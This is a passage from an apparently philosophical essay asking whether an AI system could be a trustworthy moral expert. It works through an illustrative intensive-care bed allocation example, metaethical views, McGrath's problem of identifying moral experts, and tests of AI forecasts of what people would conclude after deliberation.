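The same could easily happen to the hospital committee. A year after adopting the survival score, the members might still say they care about fairness and need, but judge the year by how many of the admitted patients survived, because that is the figure they have. Nguyen calls this application capture, where people describe their values as before but use the metric to judge whether they are living up to them. He doesn't object to every use of a metric, and a nurse at three in the morning needs something simple. The committee stays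 in charge of the score if it regularly asks whether the score still serves what the members care about, and changes or drops it when it doesn't.

An engine-like moral adviser would need a training signal, as AlphaGo Zero needed the result of each game. Its designers would tend to choose something they could measure, such as survival rates. The system might become superhuman at raising those rates, and a committee that deferred to it on ethics would be treating that skill as moral judgment.

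### Four ways to keep score

Suppose the committee avoids capture and sits down to choose its objective with care. The following figures are invented purely for illustration. Forty patients need intensive care, the hospital has 20 beds, and nobody survives without one. There are four groups of ten patients:

- Older patients with no long-standing illness. With a bed, 90% survive, and survivors live another 10 years.
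- Middle-aged patients with no long-standing illness. With a bed, 80% survive and live another 20 years.
- Younger patients with kidney disease, who are the second-sickest group. With a bed, 60% survive and live another 30 years.
- The sickest patients, who will die within hours unless they get a bed. With one, 30% survive and live another 20 years.

| Policy (illustrative figures) | Lives saved | Life-years gained | Fairness: lowest chance of a bed for any patient | Need: beds for the ten sickest |
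|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best chance of survival first | 17 | 250 | 0% | 0 |
| Most expected life-years first | 14 | 340 | 0% | 0 |
| Lottery | 13 | 245 | 50% | 5 |
| Sickest first | 9 | 240 | 0% | 10 |

The first policy, the committee's current rule, gives beds to the first two groups. It saves 9 + 8 = 17 lives and gains 9 × 10 + 8 × 20 = 250 life-years. Each policy scores highest on one of the four measures, and none matches or beats another on all four.

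The fairness column is itself open to dispute. The system's output described the present rule as unjust to people with long-standing illnesses, and under that rule none of the kidney patients gets a bed. The life-years policy gives all ten a bed but turns away every older patient, and those patients could complain of age discrimination.

A machine might fill in this table more accurately than any doctor, but the committee would still have to decide which column matters most, or how many lives to give up for the sake of an even chance for everybody. Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, a law article about machines as decision-makers, calls this normative uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about what one ought to do, which can remain even when all the facts are known. It differs from disagreement because a person deciding alone could have it too. Cox objects to the usual case for machine decisions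 because people who promise a "better" decision assume they already know what better is.

Cox gives two reasons against simply picking one objective and building it in, and the hospital can illustrate both. Suppose the system counts only lives, and two versions of a rule save equally many. One version breaks ties by lot and the other in favour of the hospital's donors. The system would score the two versions the same, although nearly everyone would think the lottery fairer.

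The second reason is that a system with a single objective takes no account of how much is at stake if that objective is wrong. Imagine a committee member who thinks that life-years are probably what matters, but who gives some weight to the view that equal chances matter instead. She might sensibly choose the lottery over the present rule, because it gives up only 5 life-years out of 250 and raises the worst-off patient's chance of a bed from zero to one half. A system that counted only life-years would choose the present rule. Designers could build a system that weighs several objectives as she does, but somebody would have to set the weights.

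### What each view of morality leaves for an expert

Philosophers also disagree about whether anything could make one of those columns, or a combination of them, correct. This is a question in metaethics, which studies what moral claims are and what, if anything, makes them true. Metaethical views differ on what a moral expert could be an expert in.

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. If they are right, it may be a fact that counting a long-standing illness against someone is unfair, even if every committee and every patient disagrees. There would then be a standard that a machine could meet better than people do. Similarly, a chess position with too many pieces for any tablebase is won, drawn or lost with perfect play, even when nobody knows which. Realism therefore allows for moral expertise in the fullest sense, but it doesn't guarantee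 that people or machines can discover the moral facts.

On constructivism, moral truths are fixed by what follows from the standpoint or commitments of agents. Some constructivists, in the tradition of Kant, think all rational agents share the relevant standpoint, which would give everyone the same answers. Others begin with the commitments a particular person actually has. Either way, there is room for an expert at working out what follows, and a machine might be much better at this than people are, just as a program that knows the rules can work out endgames that defeated human analysts. On the second version, though, the answers depend on whose commitments it starts from. Two hospitals with different commitments could ask the same system about the same rule, and it could correctly tell one that the rule is fair and the other that it is not. (A related proposal replaces winning with what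 people would endorse on reflection.)

Relativists think moral claims are true or false only relative to the outlook of a culture or a person. On this view, moral expertise resembles knowledge of the law. An English barrister can know English law far better than her clients, but this doesn't make English law more correct than French law. Similarly, an AI system could be an expert on one community's morality and have no standard for ranking it against another's.

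Expressivism seems to leave the least room for deferring to a machine. On this view, a person who calls a rule unjust is expressing an attitude towards it, not reporting a fact. In the simplest version, emotivism, one person's attitudes can't be more accurate than another's. A machine could still correct the factual beliefs behind someone's attitudes or point out that those attitudes conflict with each other. Later expressivists, such as Simon Blackburn, try to keep more of ordinary moral talk. They say that people can make sense of some attitudes being better than others, because they also have attitudes about good ways to form attitudes. An expressivist who admires patience and impartiality could therefore admire a machine's judgment more than her own. But someone who admired other qualities might not, and there may be no neutral standard to decide between them.

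LaCroix and Luccioni (2025), in *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics*, argue from this variety that nobody can make a benchmark for ethics. A benchmark is a set of test questions with a way of scoring the answers. Scoring requires correct answers, they say, and so takes realism for granted. Their main example is the Moral Machine, an online game that asks people how a self-driving car should behave when a crash is unavoidable. A car that always did what most players chose would score perfectly on that data, but the score would show only that its choices matched those of most players, who may be wrong.

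They are right about the Moral Machine, but their general argument overlooks constructivism, which allows correct moral answers without moral realism. They also argue that even if moral facts exist, no benchmark can cover the endless variety of rare situations a system might face. That is a serious problem for certifying a system as ethical in general, but a less serious one for comparing two advisers on questions a hospital faces every winter. Similarly, people can still compare Go programs on ordinary positions despite KataGo's trouble with ring-shaped groups of stones.

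### Is morality the wrong kind of question for a machine?

On a stronger view, it makes no sense to look for a machine that is better at morality. Schneier comes close to this view. He expects the best AI to surpass people at fact-based tasks, as it has at chess, but expects fundamental value judgments to remain with humans. He says the question of immigration policy has no single right answer, because it depends on feelings, values and what a society holds dear. The same goes for a conflict between one person's right to play music and a neighbour's right to quiet. Once people have worked out the rules, machines might apply them and return the hard cases to people.

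A question can lack a single right answer and still have many wrong ones. In many chess positions, several moves are equally good because each leads to a draw with best play. An engine is no better than a grandmaster at choosing among those moves, but it is far better at avoiding the moves that lose. Similarly, there could be several defensible immigration policies and many more indefensible ones, and a machine might be better than a parliament at telling which are which.

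The strong claim also implies that no human is better at value judgments than any other, since it treats them as only a matter of feeling. A judge who has spent thirty years learning to see both sides of a dispute would have no better moral judgment than a spoiled child, which few people believe. Anyone who thinks some people judge better than others has accepted a scale of some kind, and needs a reason to exclude machines from it. Schneier's reason is that justice is inherently a human quality. Perhaps a machine that has never been afraid or in pain would misunderstand what matters to patients. That would be a good reason to suspect it of making mistakes, but the suspicion assumes that moral judgments can be mistaken.

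Part of Schneier's view survives these objections because it may be about who is entitled to decide. A society might reasonably insist on settling its own immigration policy even if someone else would settle it better. One of his readers suggests that once people choose how to combine everyone's values, there probably is a best policy, and AI might find it more easily than people. But choosing how to combine those values is itself a moral decision. For example, the lottery and the survival rule are two ways of combining 40 patients' claims to 20 beds.

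Ethics could have an objective even though people disagree about what it is, just as wars have causes even though historians disagree about them. People disagree about morality partly because they know different facts, have something to gain, or haven't thought about it for long. But disagreement that persists among informed and impartial people is some evidence that a question has no answer, or that nobody has a good way to find it. The second possibility weakens the case for deferring to an AI nearly as much as the first.

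Some moral questions have answers on nearly every metaethical view. For example, it would be wrong to refuse patients empty beds and let them die because the nurse dislikes their accents. A realist can call this a fact. It also follows from almost any set of commitments and is part of almost every culture's morality, and almost everyone has the attitude an expressivist would say it expresses. The main exception is error theory, which holds that all moral claims are false because there are no moral facts. Leaving the beds empty is also wrong under the rival objectives, since it saves fewer lives and life-years and does nothing for fairness or need.

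When the objectives agree, a machine could help only if people haven't noticed the agreement. It might discover, for instance, that the hospital could safely move recovering patients out a day earlier and so free two more beds. The committee could adopt that plan without settling which objective matters most. The discovery is mostly factual, so accepting it would be impure moral deference.

A purely moral discovery of this kind is harder to recognise at the time. If an adviser had told doctors in 1955 to stop hiding terminal diagnoses, many of them would have taken the advice as evidence of the adviser's bad judgment. Most doctors today would say the adviser was right, but doctors in 1955 could not have tested the advice by playing a match, as people can with a game engine.

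## Does anything in ethics play the part of winning, losing and playing again?

Outside ethics, someone who disagrees with nearly all the qualified people can sometimes prove that she is right. Cosker-Rowland (2019) gives an example in *Companions in Guilt Arguments in the Epistemology of Moral Disagreement*. In 1990 a reader asked the magazine columnist Marilyn vos Savant about a game show in which a contestant picks one of three doors, hoping to find a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens a different door with a goat behind it and lets the contestant switch. Vos Savant advised switching. Professors and people with doctorates in mathematics wrote in to say she was wrong. Cosker-Rowland notes that the controversy died down only after vos Savant and the magazine pooled about 1,000 experiments by schools. In these experiments people played the game repeatedly, and those who switched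 won more often.

Sarah McGrath, the philosopher behind the term "pure moral deference", argues that ethics has nothing like those experiments.

### McGrath's argument

McGrath's paper *Moral Disagreement and Moral Expertise* (2008) begins with ordinary disagreements. Suppose you think the train leaves at a quarter past the hour, and your friend Alice thinks it leaves at half past. If you know she used an old timetable, you can keep your view. But if you have no more reason to think the mistake is hers than yours, you don't know when the train leaves. She thinks people are in this position about the death penalty, abortion and eating meat.

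Many people deny that humans evolved from other species, but others can still know that it happened because the relevant experts agree. To rely on experts in the same way in ethics, though, we would have to know who they are, and McGrath says that this takes an "independent check, one not itself subject to significant controversy". Weather forecasters have one, since anybody can see whether it rained. In Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast interview, *Sarah McGrath*, she adds the example of cobblers, who may hold rival theories of shoemaking but whose customers can tell which shoes are comfortable and last. Peter Singer, a utilitarian, and Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian, also have rival theories, but we would have to use our own moral judgment to find out which of them is the more reliable moral judge.

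McGrath concludes that our controversial moral beliefs do not amount to knowledge. The case against relying on a moral machine depends only on her point about identifying experts, not on that conclusion. Sherman (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, points out that McGrath allows that some people may answer moral questions much better than others. On her view, the hospital could already own a system that is excellent at ethics and have no way to find out.

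In a summary of her later book *Moral Knowledge*, McGrath (2023) says that when people choose moral authorities, they credit good judgment to those who mostly agree with them about particular issues, and rarely to someone who often contradicts them. This makes it hard for an adviser to earn their trust by having better judgment than they do. Suppose the hospital committee tries its system on 100 old cases and the system agrees with the committee's decisions in 90. If the system is wiser than the committee, the evidence is in the other ten, which the committee has marked as errors.

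The philosopher Michael Cholbi calls a closely related difficulty the credentials problem. Moral experts don't need another expert's advice, while people who do need advice know too little to tell whether it is right. Pierson and Gibert put a version of this problem to McGrath. Someone with a terrible sense of direction can still find a good navigator by noticing who gets to the destination, but someone with terrible moral judgment will tend to pick advisers who share it.

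Moral expertise comes in degrees, and a committee that judges most cases well may have some ability to recognise a better judge. But it consults an adviser on the cases it finds hardest. Cholbi (2018), in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory*, makes this point by comparing ethics with science. Physicists with incompatible theories can all count as experts when their theories predict the same observations. In ethics, the nearest thing to observations is judgments about particular cases, and those judgments are usually what people disagree about when they consult a moral expert.

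### Choosing between experts without being one

The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked a more general question in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001): how can a novice choose between two experts who disagree? He lists five sources of evidence:

- the arguments that the experts give
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals by third parties, including formal qualifications
- signs of interest or bias
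- track records.

A grandmaster choosing between two engines can go by their track records alone. Goldman uses the example of an eclipse to explain how even a novice can judge an expert by her track record. Most people can't tell whether an astronomer's prediction is right when she makes it, but anyone can look up on the day and see whether the eclipse happens. No one can make a similar observation to check the judgment that a survival score is unfair to kidney patients, so ethics mostly lacks track records as a source of evidence.

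The committee can still judge partly by arguments. Its members can follow much moral reasoning, and they will notice a contradiction or a false statement about dialysis. When listeners can't follow an argument, Goldman suggests that it may still help to watch which expert handles objections better. This is a poor way to judge a language model, because it can answer almost any objection fluently.

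An AI's moral judgments can still be checked against expert agreement where it exists. According to *Moral Expertise in Clinical Ethics*, hospital ethicists agree that patients with the capacity to decide are entitled to make bad decisions or refuse all treatment, and that a surrogate's job is to speak for the patient. If a system denied this, we would want an explanation. But on the questions McGrath has in mind, the supposed experts are as divided as everyone else.

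Third-party appraisals leave the same problem, since somebody has to know that the appraisers are good moral judges. A doctorate in ethics shows that other philosophers thought the candidate argued well. Lohmar (2021), in *Future Selves and Present Moral Philosophers*, thinks it is evidence of more. He imagines giving an average person extra hours to think about how much she should donate to charity, then the relevant literature, and then critics as well prepared as she is. Each step should make her more reliable, and moral philosophers have taken all of them. This is a sensible reason to expect better judgment from them, but it is based on their preparation rather than their results. Chess analysts had also prepared thoroughly, and they still wrongly believed that two bishops could not usually beat a lone knight.

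Evidence of bias works best of the five. Sherman reports that McGrath, answering a critic, accepted that abolitionists had good reason to trust their own judgment over that of slavery's defenders, because money from the slave trade had probably distorted the defenders' moral views. People could see who profited from slavery without first settling whether it was wrong. They know that money distorts judgment because it does so on questions whose answers they can check. If the company behind the hospital's system also sold dialysis equipment, that would be a reason to recheck the system's verdict in favour of kidney patients.

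Looking for bias mostly shows the committee whom to distrust. An adviser with nothing to gain may still be no more reliable than a coin toss, so after ruling out those with something to gain, the committee still needs a way to rank the rest.

### Is ethics any worse off than other subjects?

Nobody can check perception as a whole without using perception, or check memory without remembering how earlier checks turned out. People can still know things through perception and memory, such as what they had for breakfast. The lack of an outside check doesn't rule out knowledge in those cases, so it need not rule it out in ethics.

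That is a fair answer to the sceptic, but it doesn't help the committee much, because we have excellent ways to use perception itself to find out who perceives better. Suppose one person claims to read a sign that is a blur to everyone else. The others can check by walking up to the sign. They still rely on their eyes, but at a distance where their eyes work well and they all agree. The nearest moral equivalent may be to think for longer or learn more about the people involved, but people who have done both often still disagree.

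McGrath's standard for a check may also be too strict. Cosker-Rowland discusses a reply by Jason Decker and Daniel Groll, who point out that some pastors believe the earth is under 10,000 years old and that God planted fossils that look older. These pastors dispute the check that scientists rely on, but surely we still know that the earth is old. Cosker-Rowland defends McGrath by adding a principle of simplicity, on which a theory is worse, other things equal, if it needs extra kinds of things, such as a supernatural planter of fossils. Even the pastors seem to accept this principle in general. So a check can be good even if many people reject its results, provided they share the standards behind it. The committee has no such shared standard for weighing lives saved against equal chances.

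Another reply to McGrath is that many moral claims are uncontroversial. She accepts this and exempts beliefs with widespread consensus from her argument. We could use such claims to identify a very bad adviser, but they are less useful for finding one better than ourselves, because every decent person would get them right, much as every competent chess player takes an undefended queen.

The moral claims that people find uncontroversial change, too. *Moral Knowledge*, Phillips's (2020) review of McGrath's book, quotes her remark that the injustice of slavery now seems obvious to many people but would have seemed obviously false to countless others who fully understood the claim. Phillips suggests that claims about moral reasons are safer examples, such as that if an action would cause pain, that is a reason not to do it. The hospital committee already accepts that claim, but it has several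 good reasons on each side and wants to know how to weigh them.

Williamson (2022), in *Unexceptional Moral Knowledge*, argues that if there are moral truths, there is nothing special about knowing them. He thinks you can know that slavery is wrong even if you would have thought it acceptable had you grown up in a society that did, just as you can know that the earth is round even if you would have thought it flat had you grown up among people who were sure of it. In his view, knowledge requires that a belief could not easily have been false in similar circumstances, not that it would survive every imaginable upbringing. He also argues that people can see that a particular kicking was wrong, much as they can see that it was deliberate, without deriving the judgment from principles.

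If Williamson is right, one member of the committee may simply know that its rule is unfair. But another member is just as sure that it is fair, and the rest can't use Williamson's account to decide which of them to believe. A person can know something without being able to show others that she knows it, but they have grounds to defer to her only if she can show it.

Williamson comes closer to what the committee needs when he imagines a woman of wide experience whom people consult in difficult conflicts. Her advice has generally led to outcomes that almost everyone later regards as fair and reasonable. He thinks it could make sense to follow her advice without second-guessing it, and he seems right. The losing side has every motive to complain, so it is some evidence of her fairness when even the losers come to think her decisions were fair. People could try to establish a similar record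 for a machine, perhaps starting with disputes about hospital rotas. But the record would be only as reliable as people's hindsight, and people often come to accept an arrangement simply because they have to live with it.

### What could count as a result?

McGrath thinks that experience can bear on moral beliefs. Suppose you believe that some practice is seriously wrong and that your neighbour is a good person who would do nothing seriously wrong. If you then learn that your neighbour does it, you might reasonably become less sure that it is wrong. Phillips notes that this observation bears on the moral question only because you also assume that your neighbour is good. Such evidence can mislead, since decent people have gone along with terrible practices that few around them recognised as wrong.

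The most promising kinds of moral feedback, of which regret is the most familiar, all depend on some moral assumption like this. Lohmar argues that after people have gathered the facts, looked for bias and talked a decision over, they can often see exactly what their first reaction missed. McGrath suggests extending this to other people. If I have usually come to agree with you after our past disagreements, I have some reason to think you are right about our present ones. But regret can also follow the right decision. When intensive-care beds run short, every policy leaves some patients to die, and any caring doctor will be sorry afterwards. To learn from her regret, she has to ask whether she did wrong or only had a terrible choice to make. And coming to agree with someone is weak evidence that they were right if they are very good at persuading people.

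The people a decision affects may know things about it that nobody else does. *Moral Expertise, Marginalisation, & Deference* argues that members of an oppressed group are often better placed to become experts on the oppression they experience. Kidney patients can tell the committee what life on dialysis is like, and perhaps that it is much better than the members think. Someone still has to judge whether a complaint shows an injustice or an unavoidable loss, because older patients would complain just as sincerely under the policy that turned them away. The committee would also hear from an unrepresentative group, because under any policy only the patients who got beds and survived can say whether they thought it was fair.

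McGrath also mentions unrest, since people often protest when their society treats them unjustly. But some people have rioted to keep others out of their schools.

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill proposed that people should be free to try different ways of living, so that experience could show what each was worth. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson developed this idea of "experiments in living" in a 1991 paper that treats Mill's own life as one. His father brought him up on Jeremy Bentham's theory that pleasure is the only good and that pleasures differ only in amount. At twenty, Mill realised that he would not be happy even if all the reforms he was working for came about, and he fell into a depression from which poetry helped him recover. Anderson takes the crisis as evidence against Bentham's theory, and thinks that Mill's later view, that some pleasures are higher in kind than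 others, better explains both the crisis and the recovery. A Benthamite could answer that Mill was overworked and had not been getting enough pleasure. Even someone who rejects that answer still has to judge whether Mill's later life was better.

Anderson's later work on Britain's abolition of slavery gives a stronger example. She argues that moral argument alone did little to move people whose power and income depended on slavery, and that campaigns and resistance by enslaved people did much to overcome their bias. Emancipation then tested predictions made by slavery's defenders, such as the claim that freed people would not work without coercion. Freed people did work, but many left the plantations to farm their own plots, and Jamaica's sugar output fell sharply.

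A planter could call that a failed experiment, but for a family with its own plot, leaving the plantation was much of the point. The experiment refuted the prediction about work, but it could not show whether success should be measured in sugar or in freedom, which was part of what the two sides had disagreed about from the beginning. Still, a defender of slavery who had money at stake and had relied on the false prediction had lost a good part of his case. This is probably as close as a moral dispute has come to having a loser whom outsiders could identify.

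### How many cases would an unreliable referee need?

If the committee accepts one of these as a referee, perhaps a panel that judges five years later whether each decision was right, the committee could score a system's past verdicts. The number of cases needed depends heavily on how good the panel is.

Take yes-or-no questions, and begin with a referee who is never wrong. The committee wants to tell a judge who is right 70% of the time from someone flipping a coin. It designs a test that the coin-flipper would pass only 5% of the time and the good judge would pass 80% of the time. The number of independent cases it needs is approximately

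n = [(1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²,

where p₀ is the coin-flipper's expected score and p₁ is the judge's. The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal curve and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With p₀ = 0.5 and p₁ = 0.7, the answer is about 37.

Now suppose the referee is right only 75% of the time and its errors are independent of the judge's. The two agree when both are right, which happens in 0.7 × 0.75 = 52.5% of cases, and when both are wrong, which happens in 0.3 × 0.25 = 7.5%. So the judge scores 60%, while the coin-flipper still scores 50%. The gap has halved, so the test needs about 153 cases, roughly four times as many as before.

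A system can do better than a coin flip and still do worse than the committee, so doing better than chance is not enough to justify deference. The last column of the table gives the number of cases needed to show that a system is right 80% of the time, assuming the members somehow know that they are right 70% of the time.

| Referee is right | Cases to tell a 70% judge from a coin-flipper | Cases to tell an 80% judge from a 70% judge |
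|---|---|---|
| 100% of the time | 37 | 119 |
| 75% of the time | 153 | 583 |
| 60% of the time | 964 | 3,829 |

A committee that faced 20 hard questions a year would need about 29 years to collect 583 cases, and the hospital would have replaced the system many times by then. The cases must also be independent, so if the committee applies the same rule about beds on 37 winter nights, those nights raise only one moral question.

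The credentials problem is less severe when errors are independent, because a mediocre referee can then recognise a judge better than itself. A referee who is right 75% of the time will agree with an equally good judge in 62.5% of cases, but with a perfect judge in 75%. So people who are only somewhat better than chance could in principle pick out an expert, given enough cases.

Scoring a judge against the panel's verdicts no longer works if the two tend to make the same mistakes. A system that predicted the panel's verdicts perfectly would score 100 on 100 cases, even if the panel got 25 of them wrong. A judge who was right every time would score 75 and look worse. More cases would only make the committee more confident in the wrong choice, because the score measures agreement with the panel. An AI system that learned about ethics from what people write, and from their ratings of its answers,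 could easily share many of a human panel's errors, and the committee could not tell from the scores how many.

### Choices that nobody can replay

Anyone can set up a chess position again to test whether the player should have moved the bishop instead, but when a doctor gives the last hospital bed to one of two patients, nobody sees what would have happened if she had given it to the other.

Experiments can fill part of this gap. If a hospital allocates beds by lottery, it can compare patients who won with those who lost to learn how much a bed improves the average chance of survival. It could also try two rules in different months and ask patients and staff about both. For decisions that are frequent and easy to reverse, such as visiting hours, such trials may give the committee nearly everything it needs. But even a perfect trial of the bed rules would not show whether a lottery is fairer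 than another rule.

Other choices, such as whether a country goes to war or a couple has a child, come only once. To build a track record from such choices, we have to group similar ones together, and it takes moral judgment to decide which differences between two wars matter. The choice may also change what a person cares about, and so how they judge it later. A new father who is glad he had a child is judging by what he cares about now, and he might have been just as glad if he had chosen not to have one.

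Some moral mistakes destroy the evidence that would have exposed them. A patient who died in 1955 believing that he would recover could never tell his doctor how he would have spent his last months had he known. Mistakes in ethics also hurt people, which limits how much anyone can learn by making them. AlphaGo Zero could lose millions of games to itself without hurting anyone, but nobody could let a program learn to allocate intensive-care beds by trial and error on real patients. The program's designers could run millions of simulations of the hospital instead, but they would first have to tell the program which results to count as wins.

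## Can predicting what people would endorse on reflection replace the win?

Researchers could define a win in ethics as reflective endorsement, meaning what people would accept after getting fuller information, hearing arguments and taking time to think. They could then score an AI system on how well it predicts which moral views people will come to accept. If the system predicted well, the hospital committee could ask it what its members would think of their rule after a month of study and discussion, and adopt that view now.

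Just as an engine's evaluation forecasts the outcome of a game, the AI system would forecast the outcome of a discussion the committee hasn't had. Checking the forecast wouldn't take good moral judgment, because anyone can see whether the members changed their minds.

### Where the idea comes from

In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), Rawls calls people competent moral judges if they are reasonably intelligent, know ordinary facts about the world, reconsider their opinions when they hear new reasons, and can imagine other people's interests with sympathy. He uses only the judgments they make when they have looked into the facts, feel sure and have nothing to gain. He then looks for principles that would lead to the same judgments. To avoid arguing in a circle, he doesn't define the judges by their moral views. Someone could therefore identify them without first settling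 who is right about ethics, though a critic might say that requiring sympathy already takes a side.

Rawls later called the state in which people's principles fit their views about cases "reflective equilibrium". *Justice After Identity* (2026) describes the process as adjusting considered judgments, general principles and background theories to one another, with no single foundational rule. Suppose a committee member believes that intensive care beds should go wherever they save the most lives, and also that it would be wrong to turn someone away for using a wheelchair. If she learns that wheelchair users survive intensive care less often, she has to change one of these views or add an exception. Carlsmith notes that philosophers can still end up accepting different ways of making their views fit together.

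Roderick Firth's ideal observer theory (1952) is about what makes moral judgments true. It holds, roughly, that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows all the non-moral facts, can vividly imagine everyone's experience, and is impartial, dispassionate and consistent, but is otherwise a normal person. *Artificial Moral Advisors* (Liu, Moore and colleagues, 2022) discusses a plan by the philosophers Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu to build software along these lines. Users would declare their moral principles and the software would work out what those principles require, within fixed limits such as never advising theft.

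The most ambitious version is coherent extrapolated volition, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 as a goal for a superintelligence. As *Positive Alignment* (2026) summarises it, the machine should try to understand what humanity would want if people were wiser, better informed and less confused, and had more time to deliberate. Yudkowsky imagines religious fundamentalists, about to finish the first superintelligence, considering how things would look if an atheist were building it instead. In the story, the two sides accept each other's arguments and decide not to impose their moralities on one another. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) objects that the proposal attributes all moral disagreement to misunderstanding, too little time to think, or impulses that our best selves would reject.

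A prediction test doesn't need humanity to agree on anything, because the system can make a separate forecast for each person.

### How to run the test

Suppose the hospital recruits 200 local people to spend a weekend deliberating about its rule for intensive-care beds.

1. Each participant answers in private whether the rule is fair.
2. The system receives these answers and some background on each person. For each participant, it gives a probability that he or she will call the rule unfair at the end. An outside body locks the forecasts away.
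3. The participants read balanced material, question doctors, patients and ethicists who disagree, and talk in small groups. The system takes no part.
4. Each participant answers the same question in private again.
5. The outside body opens the forecasts and scores them.

The Brier score, a common measure of such forecasts, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome is 1 if the participant calls the rule unfair and 0 if she doesn't. A forecast of 0.8 scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if she calls it unfair and (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64 if she doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 0.5 always scores 0.25.

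The Brier score, where lower is better, rewards honest forecasts. If the true chance is 80%, a forecast of 0.8 has an expected score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Exaggerating to 1.0 or hedging at 0.6 raises the expected score to 0.20.

A low score alone doesn't show that a system can predict the effects of reflection, because most people will probably leave the weekend with the opinion they brought. Suppose 15% change their minds. A forecaster who knows nothing about ethics or the participants could give everyone an 85% chance of repeating their first answer, and would score 0.85 × 0.0225 + 0.15 × 0.7225, or about 0.13. A system with the same score would beat the 0.25 from always guessing 0.5, but its score would not show any insight into how reflection changes people. A score of 0.10 would improve on the forecaster's by about a fifth.

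Some participants would also answer differently on Sunday than on Friday even if they hadn't deliberated, so the hospital needs a second group that answers on both days but doesn't deliberate in between.

*Change My View?* (2026) applies the same kind of scoring to arguments on an online forum. Language models read a post and a reply, then rate from 1 to 10 how likely the poster is to change their opinion. The researchers convert the ratings to probabilities and compare the resulting Brier scores with those of a forecast based on how often posters change their minds in general.

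### What the nearest experiments found

As of October 2026, no published study seems to have run the full test on moral questions. The closest evidence is about factual and political questions.

In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) made an early attempt to predict what people would conclude after deliberating. They asked more than 800 people to give probabilities for claims. Some were estimates, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg, and others were statements by American politicians, which participants could research online. Each person gave a quick answer after 15 or 30 seconds and could revise it over the next few minutes. Algorithms then tried to predict the final answer. On the estimation questions, the best algorithm had a mean squared error of 0.098, against 0.138 for always guessing 50%. On the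 political statements, the improvement was smaller, with an error of 0.123 against 0.137.

Evans and colleagues acknowledge that their data had serious limitations. Slow answers improved on fast ones less than they had hoped, and they could hardly distinguish differences between people from noise. The best algorithm ignored both the content of the question and who was answering. They also did not include a baseline that repeated each person's quick answer, so the scores don't show how well the algorithms predicted the effect of thinking.

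In a comparison that matters for ethics, they gave a model the correct answers and had it predict that everyone would end up certain of them. Its errors, 0.216 and 0.242, were much larger than those from always guessing 50%, because people given more time were often still unsure or wrong. The correct answers improved its predictions only when it also accounted for how people usually respond to true and false claims.

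Deliberative polls come closer to the hospital's weekend, and lack only the sealed forecast. The political scientist James Fishkin developed them to find out what a representative sample of the public would think with time and resources to consider an issue (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, *DeliberationBench*, 2026). Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced material, small-group discussions and access to competing experts, and then survey them again.

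In 2017, South Korea held such a poll on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. At the start, 57.0% of participants who took a side favoured resuming. The figure was 59.3% after presentations and study materials, and 59.2% after a three-day deliberation session. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, had six language models play 498 people from the first survey and debate in groups of six. With every model, a majority ended up in favour of halting construction. A forecast of no change from the first survey would have missed the panel's final figure by 2.2 percentage points, while the simulations missed it by 10 to 29.

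The simulated citizens also moved about as far when they couldn't see what the others had said, so discussion can't have caused most of their movement. The comparison puts the models at a slight disadvantage, because they were given only each person's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The total can also stay steady while people change their minds in opposite directions, which a test with individual forecasts would detect.

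In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) ran a similar comparison with America in One Room, a 2019 deliberative poll of 526 American voters. They gave models 13 facts about each participant. On questions about supporters of the opposing party, the real participants became 0.21 points less hostile on a scale from 0 to 10, while GPT-5.1's simulated participants became 0.50 points more hostile. Those simulated by three other models became less hostile, but by five to seven times too much, and DeepSeek V3's hardly changed. Predicting no change would have been more accurate than any of the five models, though only slightly more accurate than DeepSeek. When the researchers replaced the political briefing with articles about pasta, gardening and chess, the simulated participants became 0.75 points less hostile in both models they tested. Newer models have replaced these, but the Korean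 study included GPT-6-sol and found much the same problem.

Models have done better at predicting what people already think. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues gave a language model the transcripts of two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans. The model predicted their answers to a large social survey 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. Nobody asked the participants to reflect in between, so the result provides little evidence about how reflection would change their views. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) reports that people and language models revise their opinions in systematically different ways when they read arguments.

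Role-playing a person also differs from forecasting what that person will do. A model asked for a probability might do better, if only by learning that most people don't change their minds. Such a test would have to use deliberations that haven't happened yet, because all six models that Jang and colleagues tested could already state the Korean panel's recommendation when asked directly.

### A weekend is not ideal reflection

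If a group of doctors had spent a weekend in 1955 discussing whether to hide terminal diagnoses from patients, they would probably still have favored hiding them at the end. A system that predicted this would have scored very well, but a doctor who deferred to it would have gone on misleading his patients. A system that predicted what doctors would think a generation later would have scored badly when checked against the group's views after that weekend.

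Researchers can partly deal with this by following participants for longer, to test whether a system that predicts people's conclusions after a weekend of deliberation also predicts their conclusions after a month and a year. AlphaGo Zero's fast games closely predicted the result of its slow match. If a system's accuracy held up as people reflected for longer, there would be some reason to trust its forecasts about reflection that nobody has time to carry out.

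But nobody can arrange for a participant to know every relevant fact and vividly imagine every patient's life, so the last step to Firth's ideal observer can't be checked. Forethought suggests that AI will find moral truth more easily if that truth depends on what we would care about in certain hypothetical conditions, because what we would care about is verifiable. That holds only for conditions that someone can bring about, so people would have to trust an extrapolation to ideal ones.

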